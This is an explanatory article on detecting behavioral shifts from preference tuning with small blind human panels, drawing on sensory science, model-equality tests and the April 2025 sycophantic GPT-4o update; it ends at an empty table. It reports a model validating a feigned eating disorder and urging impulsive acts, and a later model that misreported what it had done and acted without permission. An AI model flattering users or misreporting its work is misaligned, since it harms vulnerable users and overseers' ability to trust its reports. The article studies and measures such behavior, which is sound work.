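# Small human panels for detecting how preference tuning changed a language model's behavior

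## Preference tuning, trained panels and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Preference tuning is a late stage of training in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from judgments of which of several responses is better. It strongly influences how the model comes across, including how long and warm its answers are and how it declines requests. It can also change these qualities in ways the developer didn't intend and may not know about.

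A small human panel is one way to detect how preference tuning changed a language model's behavior. The idea comes from sensory science, in which food companies use trained tasters as measuring instruments. Around ten people learn a shared vocabulary, then read responses from the model before and after tuning without knowing which is which. They report whether the two versions differ, in what ways, and by how much. The best evidence that a panel might be worth the trouble, even though software can score thousands of responses overnight, comes from a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released and withdrew within a week in April 2025.

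### How a reward changes qualities nobody chose

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers then train it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning) before starting preference tuning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's post-mortem on the April update, describes a cycle in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model then rates the responses, because a training run produces too many for people to read. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the comparisons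 directly, without a separate reward model.

Nobody in this cycle has to specify a tone or a length. A rater picks the better response as a whole, and whatever else the winning responses have in common comes along with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give this a mathematical form. They treat a model as a probability distribution over responses, because a model does not have one fixed answer to a prompt. It normally picks its words partly at random, so the same question asked twice tends to get two different responses. Tuning reweights that distribution. In the idealized case,

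$$\pi_{\text{later}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{earlier}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward, $\beta$ the strength of the optimization and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It follows that the average change in any measurable quality of the responses equals the covariance between that quality and $e^{\beta r}$ among the earlier version's responses, divided by $Z$. In plain terms, a quality grows if the responses that already had more of it also tended to earn more reward. Shapira and his co-authors care about sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled. But the theorem holds for any bounded quality. Length would do, or the number of apologies.

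As an invented example, suppose the earlier version agrees with a user's mistake in 20 percent of its responses and corrects it in the other 80 percent, and that agreeing responses carry twice the weight $e^{\beta r}$ of correcting ones. After tuning, the share of agreeing responses is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33 percent. If the earlier version had agreed only 1 percent of the time, the same reward would have raised that to about 2 percent, a change few readers would notice. Even the shift from 20 to 33 percent is hard to detect from one response per version. There is a 60 percent chance that the two responses behave alike, a 27 percent chance that the later one looks more agreeable, and a 13 percent chance that it looks less so.

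The derivation assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, but Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply, generated 64 responses per prompt that gave in to the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing responses earned the higher average reward. When the researchers then had a model write several responses and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Somebody who checks a new version on a handful of favourite questions could therefore easily misjudge whether agreement rose or fell overall.

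A reward can have side effects even when it doesn't involve users' approval. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several generations of its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, with a reward for playful language. In 76.2 percent of the datasets its staff audited, the reward gave outputs with creature words higher scores than outputs for the same task without them. This is roughly the covariance in the formula, found after the fact. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions in them, but the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in training samples without the Nerdy instructions.

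Other side effects are too spread out to detect by counting words. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) compared short stories from two open model families before tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, and again after DPO. When scored by a model from the other family, the tuned models' stories were less surprising per token (a word or piece of a word) than the base model's, by 7.0 to 9.2 percent in one family and 24 to 25 percent in the other. This effect was presumably unintended. Part of it came from supervised fine-tuning, so a before-and-after comparison has to start from the version just before the tuning under study.

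### The GPT-4o update

In early 2025, GPT-4o handled most conversations in ChatGPT, which OpenAI said had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. This explanation is plausible and fits the mathematics above, but the post-mortem reports no experiment that isolates the thumbs signal from the other changes.

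Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the candidate on fixed datasets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. In small A/B tests, it gave some users the new version and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. Experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave) well also did what staff called "vibe checks", talking to the new version at length to see whether it felt right.

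The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Nobody flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and no deployment evaluation tracked it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions, despite the good evaluation and A/B test results, and decided to launch it.

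OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. The updated model flattered users and, worse, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user feigned an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate the hunger pangs, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first explained the problem publicly in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a long post-mortem on May 2.

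Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog entry named after OpenAI's post-mortem, thought the biggest miss was that OpenAI had let its automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI more or less agrees, since it wrote that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other metrics. The A/B result is also a reason for particular caution because the test counted thumbs-up clicks, which the update had trained the model to earn. A version that had learned to please people at the expense of candour would do well in both training and the A/B test.

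But the episode supports less than people usually conclude from it. The testers noticed a difference but did not identify it, and "slightly off" could have meant something as minor as too many exclamation marks. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be harmless. Their complaint in April was very informative if they had been content with all the earlier updates, but if they complain about every launch, it carried almost no information and looks prescient only because this launch went badly. The post-mortem gives no record of their reactions to earlier updates, and perhaps none exists.

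A comparison with the earlier version does not show that the earlier version was sound. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Checks between versions since then

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with personality, hallucination, deception or reliability. It said it would "commit to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its deployment evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates.

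Some of this is visible in OpenAI's 2026 publications. *GPT 5 6 August Updates* reports safety evaluations for a revision of a model already in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released this kind of update with hardly any explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessors on behavior closely related to tone, and reports that it was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgmental caveats. The company also introduced alignment evaluations (tests of whether the model keeps to what its developers and users intend) that such a model must pass before staff can use it internally.

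Later that September OpenAI cancelled a release because of the model's behavior. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the new version was less lazy than before but was not always honest about what it had done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is a real change from 2025, but it is not quite the situation the promise was about. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, so the scores were themselves a reason not to release it. In April 2025 the numbers were good and only the people objected, and neither account of the Astra decision describes a conflict of that kind.

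The case of the word "goblin" suggests that people still notice stylistic drift by reading a model's output after release, without a set procedure. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began to look into verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check, and they found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch. The increase was easy to measure once someone knew which word to count. OpenAI has since built new tools for auditing model behavior.

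Other developers also publish behavior measurements, though not always in a form that compares versions. Willison quotes an Anthropic analysis from May 2026 of how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance. The analysis found sycophantic behavior in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. These figures show where sycophancy is concentrated, but not whether the latest round of tuning reduced or increased it.

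### Three questions from sensory science

Food companies faced a similar problem long ago. A manufacturer that changes a sweetener needs to know whether anyone will notice, and the people best able to tell are fallible, suggestible and expensive. *Next-Generation Sensory Science*, an overview from the Institute of Food Technologists, dates the field's fast growth to the years after the Second World War, which brought flavor profiling and the nine-point scale for rating how much people like a product. Quantitative descriptive analysis, in which a trained panel rates each quality of a product separately, followed in the 1970s.

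Sensory evaluation separates the questions of whether products differ, how they differ, and which one people like. Assessors test whether products differ by taking a blind discrimination test, such as picking out which samples belong together, and need not explain their choices. A trained panel describes how the products differ by rating each one on agreed attributes, such as sweetness or crunch for food, or perhaps warmth or concision for a model's responses. Untrained consumers, usually fifty or more, judge which product they like. Trained panelists don't rate liking, because training changes what they attend to and makes them poor stand-ins for the public.

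OpenAI's review in April 2025 covered liking well through the A/B tests, but it measured how the two versions differed only on the attributes its evaluations happened to include. For differences nobody had thought to list, it relied on the vibe checks. In the IFT overview, the sensory consultant Rebecca Bleibaum recalls a project on processed meats whose data came from four people at a table eating slices off the same plate. Nobody could repeat the exercise or say how much evidence it provided, though the four people's perceptions may well have been accurate. For descriptive analysis, Bleibaum recommends about ten people who each assess the product three times, which gives about thirty observations.

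Averaging over people matters because individual judgments are noisy. *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting sensory ratings of foods, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.077 among 627 untrained panelists, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The median panelist put a pair of products in the same order as the rest of the panel 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet the ranking based on the panel's average was fairly stable, with a reliability of 0.825 between random halves of the panel. At least for food, one person's feeling that something is off may therefore be weaker evidence than the pooled judgments of many people.

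### Two ways to be wrong

A panel's false-positive risk is the probability that it reports a difference when there is none, and its false-negative risk is the probability that it misses a difference that exists. Power is one minus the false-negative risk, or the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when it exists. The size must be stated because every test has high power against a large enough difference.

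Suppose a panel completes 30 independent trials of a blind task in which a guesser is right half the time, and agrees beforehand to declare a difference if 20 or more answers are correct. If the two versions are indistinguishable, the panel will still reach 20 about 5 percent of the time. If the difference is slight, so that assessors are right on 60 percent of trials, the test detects it only 29 percent of the time. If they are right on 80 percent, the test detects it 97 percent of the time. A score of 18 would therefore be weak evidence that nothing had changed. Lowering the threshold to 18 would catch more slight differences but would also cause more false alarms, each of which may delay a developer's release.

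The vibe checks lacked these figures. A formal panel might not have noticed more than OpenAI's testers did in April 2025, but it could have attached an error rate to the impression that the model was "slightly off". With a suitable vocabulary, it might also have described the change more specifically, as "agrees with the user more than it used to".

That remains a conjecture, because no published study appears to have run a full sensory-style panel on a language model before and after preference tuning. The closest studies have only some of the elements. *TasteBench* uses models to predict what human tasters will report. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests models as readers before and after post-training, using d-prime, a standard measure of how well an observer tells things apart. Six of its 18 comparisons showed a clear drop in d-prime, but three of those six did not hold up when the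 researchers reworded or rearranged the prompt, so results from a single set of prompts may be unreliable. Nik Khah and Bahreini follow models through tuning with automated measures and no human panel. Researchers have tested the parts of the method separately, mostly on food and sometimes on text, but how well they work together on two versions of a model is still an open question.

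## What counts as a behavioral shift

A behavioral shift is a difference between the distributions of responses a model gives before and after tuning, over a stated set of prompts. Comparing one response from each version can't show whether tuning changed the model, because a model's responses vary even without tuning.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, write the condition for no difference as

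$$\pi(x)\,P(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y$$

where $\pi(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ comes up in the set, and $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the two sources (here the earlier and later versions) give response $y$ to it. The $\pi$ cancels for every prompt in the set, so its only job is to leave out the rest. If tuning changed a model's legal advice but not its recipes, there is a shift over legal prompts and none over recipe prompts.

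### Four different claims

Someone who reports that two versions of a model differ may mean that their output distributions differ at all, that a reader can notice a difference, that a named attribute differs, or that users prefer one version. People easily take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

The distributions can differ without any reader noticing. For example, if the later version opened 31 percent of its responses with "Sure", up from 30 percent, software would need about 33,000 responses from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

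Readers can also notice a difference when no attribute on the panel's list has changed. Suppose the assessors rate warmth, concision and hedging, and the later version has started ending responses with a question. They might sort the responses by version quite reliably while all three average ratings stay the same. OpenAI's testers, who felt that the April 2025 update was slightly off, may have been in this position.

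A named attribute can change a lot without making either version more popular. If the later version's answers are a third shorter, half the users may prefer them and the other half may miss the detail, so a side-by-side vote would be tied.

These claims can't be ordered so that each one implies the one before it, though. A 3 percent rise in average length is a difference in a named attribute, but few readers would notice it. In a large enough A/B test, one version might earn slightly more thumbs-up clicks even though nobody could reliably tell the two apart. But in a fair blind comparison, all the other claims require the distributions to differ, and researchers have the best automated tests for that claim.

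### Model Equality Testing

Customers who use a model through an API, a service that takes prompts from software and returns responses, can't see whether the provider is running the model it advertises. Gao and her co-authors developed a method to help them check. It can also compare an API's current responses with its earlier ones, so it also works for a model before and after tuning.

The tester first chooses the prompts and collects responses from both sources with the same settings. In the main experiments there were 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia, and the responses stopped at 50 tokens. The next step is to compare responses to the same prompt in pairs, using a string kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two texts. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which both responses have the same token:

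$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the tokens match and 0 otherwise. This measure is crude, but counting only identical responses has little power in small samples, because two long responses are hardly ever identical.

The tester then combines the similarities into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

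$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\,k(y_P, y'_P) + \mathbb{E}\,k(y_Q, y'_Q) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y_P, y_Q)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the sum of the average similarities within each version, minus twice the average similarity between them. As an invented example, suppose two responses from the earlier version match at 24 percent of positions on average, two from the later version at 28 percent, and one from each at 18 percent. The MMD is then 0.24 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.18, or 0.16. If the versions were identical, all three averages would be equal apart from sampling noise, and the MMD would be about zero.

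The tester can estimate the noise with a permutation test, which involves pooling the responses, splitting them at random into two groups, and calculating the MMD again. After perhaps a thousand such shuffles, the tester checks how often the shuffled MMD was at least as large as the real one. If this happened in fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles, the tester usually concludes that the distributions differ. Gao and colleagues mostly estimated the noise by drawing fresh samples from the reference model, but they found the same trends with shuffling.

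With an average of ten responses per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent for detecting quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision) and watermarking. When the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

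The result, however, is a single number that doesn't show which attribute differs. One provider, Perplexity, failed every audit, and the researchers had to read the responses to find out why. One prompt asked for the rest of a book reference. Three samples from the reference model gave different continuations, while all three of Perplexity's had the same publisher and year. The researchers suggested that Perplexity's responses were less varied, which is the sort of description a panel should produce.

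The size of the MMD is also a poor guide to how much a reader would care about a change. If a version starts putting "Well," before an otherwise unchanged answer, every later token shifts position and nearly all the matches disappear, while changing "safe" to "unsafe" might affect only one or two positions. On a set of programming tasks, the MMD accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services, so it was only moderately good at tracking a difference that matters to users.

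### Tests that detect more than a reader can

Much of the later work makes detection cheaper or more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. They record the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens, which some APIs report, and compare the averages over repeated requests. Their method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and they estimate that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. A reader could hardly notice any change from one token, which would often be the same before and after.

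A tester who can't see the token probabilities can still look for prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change to the model will then change which one is more likely. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses this method. It gave a model altered by one fine-tuning step a higher score than an unaltered one about 87 percent of the time. The paper describes the purpose of change detection as triggering on "any change, however small", which is reasonable for a customer who was promised a fixed model. A developer who has just tuned a model already knows that it changed, so a positive result is nearly worthless to them.

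*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares individual tokens instead of distributions. A model's random choices depend on a starting number called a seed. If a trusted copy of the model uses the same seed as the provider, more than 98 percent of the tokens should match exactly, and a larger discrepancy suggests that the provider is running something else. The method can detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. It checks whether a provider followed a specification, so a tuned model would fail it.

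Another approach is to learn which answers a model tends to give. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Forty new answers were enough to identify the right model 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent by chance. Most models name lavender as a smell, for example, but one that names petrichor tends to do so again. Unlike with an MMD, an auditor can see exactly which answers led to the identification. But knowing that a model often answers "petrichor" doesn't help much in predicting how it would console someone or decline a request.

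A tester who cares about a particular attribute can measure it directly. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) score each response for one behavior, such as toxicity, and compare the two models' distributions of scores. They also set a tolerance so that the test ignores smaller shifts. One tolerance was 0.0038, the distance on their scale between a Llama 3 model and the same model with different sampling settings. A version tuned to refuse less was 0.076 away, twenty times as far. The most toxic version was a different one, tuned on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes.

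This is much closer to what a developer wants to know, but it works only for attributes that somebody has thought of and can score automatically, and the tolerance is in the scoring software's units. For human readers, the corresponding unit is d-prime, which expresses a difference relative to perceptual noise.

### Comparing a version with itself

Any comparison of two versions needs a same-version control, in which the tester compares two sets of responses from one version as if they came from two. This shows how much responses differ even when the model hasn't changed. Richter and colleagues ran such a control by generating text twice from the same model with different seeds, and their test gave a false positive less than 5 percent of the time.

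An experiment in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) shows how easily ordinary variation could be mistaken for a behavioral shift. Zhu and Zhang had language models rank candidate solutions to arithmetic problems, then sent exactly the same requests under the same model name the next day. The rankings agreed at a rate of only 0.78, when the study plan required 0.99. Nearly all of this disagreement also appeared within a single day, since agreement was 0.805 when they repeated requests on the same day and 0.800 across days. Some of this variation arises even when a model always picks the most likely token, because a busy server processes requests in changing groups, which affects rounding.

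Food scientists have the same problem with products that vary from batch to batch. In a triangle test, an assessor gets three samples, two of one product and one of another, and picks the odd one out. This works well for uniform products such as soft drinks. For more variable products, Fiorella Sinesio of Italy's food research institute warns in ESN's *Guidelines for Consumer Testing* that the test gives "a high frequency of false statistically significant results". If two of three sausages come from one batch, assessors may pick out the third because of its batch, even if all three were made to the same recipe.

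The problem is worse with text. If two of the three samples are copies of one response, anybody can find the odd one out, regardless of which model versions produced them. If all three are different, the assessor has to ignore differences in content that have nothing to do with tuning.

The degree-of-difference method, which Aust and colleagues introduced in 1985, deals with this by measuring the ordinary variation. Assessors rate how different two samples are, on a scale from "not at all different" to "extremely different". Some pairs contain the test product and the control, and others contain two samples of the control. Ratings of the control-only pairs form a baseline, and the product counts as changed only if ratings of the test-control pairs exceed it.

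The original design compared everything with one reference batch, which can hide a real change. Suppose two control batches have a sweetness of 5 and 7, and the test batch has 3. If the first control batch is the reference, the test batch and the other control batch are both 2 points away from it, so the test batch doesn't look unusual. *Degree of difference testing* (Pecore, Stoer and colleagues, 2006) therefore compares the test batch with both control batches. Here, those distances average 3, while the control batches are only 2 points apart. The European Sensory Network (ESN) guidelines include a further version that uses two batches of each product, because the test product may vary too.

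A panel can estimate a behavioral shift by comparing the differences between two versions of a model with the ordinary variation within each version. A batch is one complete set of responses from one version to all the prompts. With two batches from the earlier version and two from the later one, each prompt gives six pairs of responses: one within the earlier version, one within the later version, and four between them. Suppose panelists use a ten-point scale to rate how much the responses in each pair differ, and the average ratings are 4.1 within the earlier version, 4.5 within the later one, and 5.0 between them. The estimated shift is 5.0 minus the average of 4.1 and 4.5, or 0.7. Without the within-version pairs, the panel would have reported a difference of 5.0, most of which is ordinary variation.

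Doubling that result gives the same arithmetic as the MMD, with a person's judgment in place of the string kernel and the signs reversed because the ratings measure difference rather than similarity. The advantage is that the assessors decide which differences count. But two travel plans for different cities will look very different even if their tone is identical. The controls remove this effect on average, but not the noise it adds. Six pairs per prompt is also a lot of reading, so ESN suggests giving each assessor only some of the pairs when there are many. Like the MMD, a rating of overall difference doesn't identify which attributes differ.

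An alternative is the "A"–"not A" test, in which assessors learn to recognize one product and then judge whether each new sample is that product. The standard from BSI, the British standards body, recommends it for samples that are hard to reproduce exactly, and a model's responses fit that description.

### The prompts are part of the claim

The same tuning can seem to change a model a lot or a little, depending on what the tester asks. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) used preference tuning to make a Llama 2 model more accurate when it wrote biographies. They counted the tokens in its responses that the untuned model would have ranked lower, and found them almost three times as often in biographies as in answers to open-ended questions on other topics. Reading only biographies would have led a panel to overestimate the effect on those other topics, while leaving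 biographies out could have caused it to miss much of the change.

If the claim is about what users experience, the prompts should be a random sample of what users ask. Even then, an average rating of agreeableness can miss a shift if agreement with users' mistakes rises on some prompts and falls on others, as it did in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. Ratings of overall difference have no direction, so these changes don't cancel out.

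Random sampling copes badly with rare shifts. Suppose tuning changed the responses to only 2 percent of prompts. The chance that $n$ random prompts include at least one of these is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

If a shift affects 2 percent of prompts, a random sample of 20 prompts has about a 33 percent chance of including at least one affected prompt. About two out of three panels using 20 prompts would therefore not see the shift, however good their assessors were. Raising the chance to 95 percent takes 149 prompts, or 2,995 if the shift affects one prompt in a thousand.

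Even 149 prompts give only a good chance of including at least one affected prompt. If ratings on affected prompts exceed the baseline by 3 points, the average over all prompts rises by only 0.06. Automated tests also have trouble detecting rare changes. Richter and colleagues note that their test is not designed to detect highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which alter a model's behavior only in response to a particular trigger.

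It helps to divide the prompts into types, such as coding, medical questions and personal advice, and sample each type separately. If all the affected prompts belong to one type that makes up 4 percent of use, and half the prompts of that type are affected, then a random sample of five prompts of that type will include at least one affected prompt 97 percent of the time. The panel can report the shift for each type, and weight the types by their share of use to estimate the overall average. Sampling by type depends on somebody having guessed the relevant type, so it's worth keeping some random prompts as well.

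Refusals are the hardest case. Most ordinary prompts don't produce one, so the panel needs a separate set of requests, ranging from harmless ones that sound dangerous to ones that any version should decline. Whether a version refuses and how it refuses are different attributes, and a change in the first makes the second harder to measure. Suppose the earlier version refuses 30 of 40 borderline requests and the later version refuses 10. The later version's refusals may seem sterner only because those 10 requests are the worst ones.

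A fairer comparison of manner uses only pairs in which both versions refused the same request. Anyone can tell a refusal from an answer, so including pairs with one of each would obscure any difference in tone. Pairs with two refusals can be scarce. If each version refuses a given request half the time, only a quarter of the pairs will contain two refusals. The tester can collect several responses to each request to get enough of these pairs, and report the refusal rates separately.

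### What to hold fixed

A comparison can also fail because something other than the model changed. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions that ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters or colors. They kept each model the same and tried 26 changes to its settings, including a neutral system prompt, a limit on answer length, and different values of temperature and top-p, which control how freely a model chooses less likely words. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed as unchanged in at least 69 percent of audits after every minor change, while DeepSeek Flash passed in at most 1 percent after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer directly.

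A change in the system prompt can be mistaken for a change in the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 36 models with themselves, and Model Equality Testing raised no false alarms. When they added a system prompt to one side of such comparisons, the test wrongly reported a different model 67 percent of the time. A test based on which software tools the model chose to use was wrong only 7 percent of the time, so some behavior depends much less on the system prompt than wording does. Tone is probably among the more sensitive behaviors, since developers often use system prompts to set it.

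People outside the company may be unable to hold the system prompt fixed, because they can't see all of it. Parikh sent a one-line question to Grok 4.7 through an intermediary and was billed for 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for the same question to GPT-4o. Most of the difference was presumably hidden text in front of the question. Reasoning settings can also differ between providers of the same model. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before answering nearly every request at 11 of 15 providers, and before answering none at three.

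Evaluators need to decide what conversation history each version sees. If each version continues its own conversation, a small difference in the first reply can make the conversations diverge, so that by the fifth turn the assessors are comparing answers to different situations. Giving both versions the same transcript avoids this. But if the earlier version wrote the model's side of that transcript, the later version may imitate its style, making the shift look smaller than it is. One solution is to use transcripts from both versions and check whether the result depends on which version wrote them.

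The tester should also collect both versions' responses over the same period, alternating between them. When Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server, with software meant to make its output repeatable, a heavy load of other requests raised disagreement 8.4-fold. A tester who sampled one version at a quiet time and the other at a busy one could mistake the effect of server load for an effect of tuning.

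Holding everything else fixed is the right way to test how tuning changed the model, but users get the model together with its system prompt. OpenAI first tried to fix its April 2025 update by changing that prompt, without further tuning. A developer who wants to know what users will notice on release day should compare the two complete products, each with its own system prompt, and run a separate comparison to find how much of the difference came from tuning.

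## Whether assessors can tell two versions apart

A blind discrimination test has a right answer, so a panel that clearly beats guessing must have noticed some difference between the two versions of the model. The tester chooses how many responses each assessor reads and whether to say what to look for. These choices can change the score more than the tuning does.

### Six common tests

In four of the tests, assessors must find the difference for themselves. In the triangle test, they pick the odd one out of three responses, and a guesser is right one time in three. In the duo-trio test, they read a reference response and then two more, and decide which came from the same version as the reference. A guesser is right half the time. In the tetrad test, assessors read two responses from each version and sort the four into two pairs by similarity. There are three ways to do this, so a guesser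 is right one time in three.

In the same-different test, the assessor sees only two responses, from either the same version or different versions, and answers "same" or "different". The test has no fixed guessing rate, because people differ in how readily they say "different". *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) calls this response bias. The "A"–"not A" test has the same problem.

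In the other two tests, the instruction names an attribute, such as warmth. In a two-alternative forced-choice (2-AFC) test, assessors read one response from each version and pick the warmer. In a three-alternative forced-choice (3-AFC) test, they read two responses from one version and one from the other, and pick the warmest. Guessing is right half the time in a 2-AFC test and a third of the time in a 3-AFC test. The 3-AFC test works only if the tester already knows which version is warmer, because the single response must come from that version. If two of the three responses did, "which is the warmest?" would have no single right answer.

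### From noisy impressions to right answers

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model in 1927 that puts all these tests on one scale. Each sample leaves an impression on the assessor, which can be written as a number, such as how warm a response seems. The impression varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution. In the simplest version, the two products have different average impressions, $\mu_{\text{earlier}}$ and $\mu_{\text{later}}$, but the same standard deviation $\sigma$. D-prime is the distance between the averages in units of that noise:

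$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{later}} - \mu_{\text{earlier}}}{\sigma}$$

An assessor then applies a decision rule to the impressions. In a 2-AFC test, the rule is to pick the response that seems warmer. The difference between the two impressions has a mean of $d'$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ (with $\sigma$ set to 1), so the chance of a correct answer is

$$P_{\text{2-AFC}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

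where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. At a d-prime of 1 this is 0.76. In other words, if assessors compare one random response from each version, the later one will seem warmer in 76 of 100 pairs.

In a 3-AFC test, the single response from the warmer version has to seem warmer than both of the others. If its impression is $z$, each of the others falls below it with probability $\Phi(z)$. Averaging over all values of $z$, with $\phi$ as the normal density, gives

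$$P_{\text{3-AFC}} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(z - d')\,\Phi(z)^2\,dz$$

When the instruction names no attribute, assessors can only compare how far apart the impressions are. In a duo-trio test, they choose whichever response seems closer to the reference. Say the reference comes from the earlier version. The assessor is right if the later response seems warmer than the matching one and the midpoint of those two lies above the reference, or if both of these things are the other way round. The two events are independent, with probabilities $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$ and $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{6})$, so

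$$P_{\text{duo-trio}} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{\sqrt{6}}\right) + 2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{\sqrt{6}}\right)$$

In a triangle test, assessors find the two closest impressions and call the remaining response odd. To be right, they have to perceive the odd response more than one and a half times as far from the midpoint of the other two as those two are from each other. This leads to

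$$P_{\text{triangle}} = 2\int_0^\infty \left\{\Phi\!\left[-z\sqrt{3} + d'\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\right] + \Phi\!\left[-z\sqrt{3} - d'\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\right]\right\}\phi(z)\,dz$$

Ennis, Ennis and colleagues (1998), in *Thurstonian models for variants of the method of tetrads*, worked out the corresponding function for the tetrad. On a single attribute, sorting by similarity means putting the two lowest impressions together and the two highest together. This is correct if both earlier responses seem less warm than both later ones, or if both seem warmer. At a d-prime of 1, the first happens 46 percent of the time and the second 3 percent. In general,

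$$P_{\text{tetrad}} = 1 - 2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(z)\left[2\,\Phi(z)\,\Phi(z-d') - \Phi(z-d')^2\right]dz$$

The table shows the chance of a correct answer for several values of d-prime. The figures follow from the formulas and agree with the tables in *Standard Practice for Estimating Thurstonian Discriminal Distances* (2003) and the tetrad standard, both published by ASTM, an American technical standards body.

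| Test | Attribute named? | Guessing | d-prime 0.5 | d-prime 1 | d-prime 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
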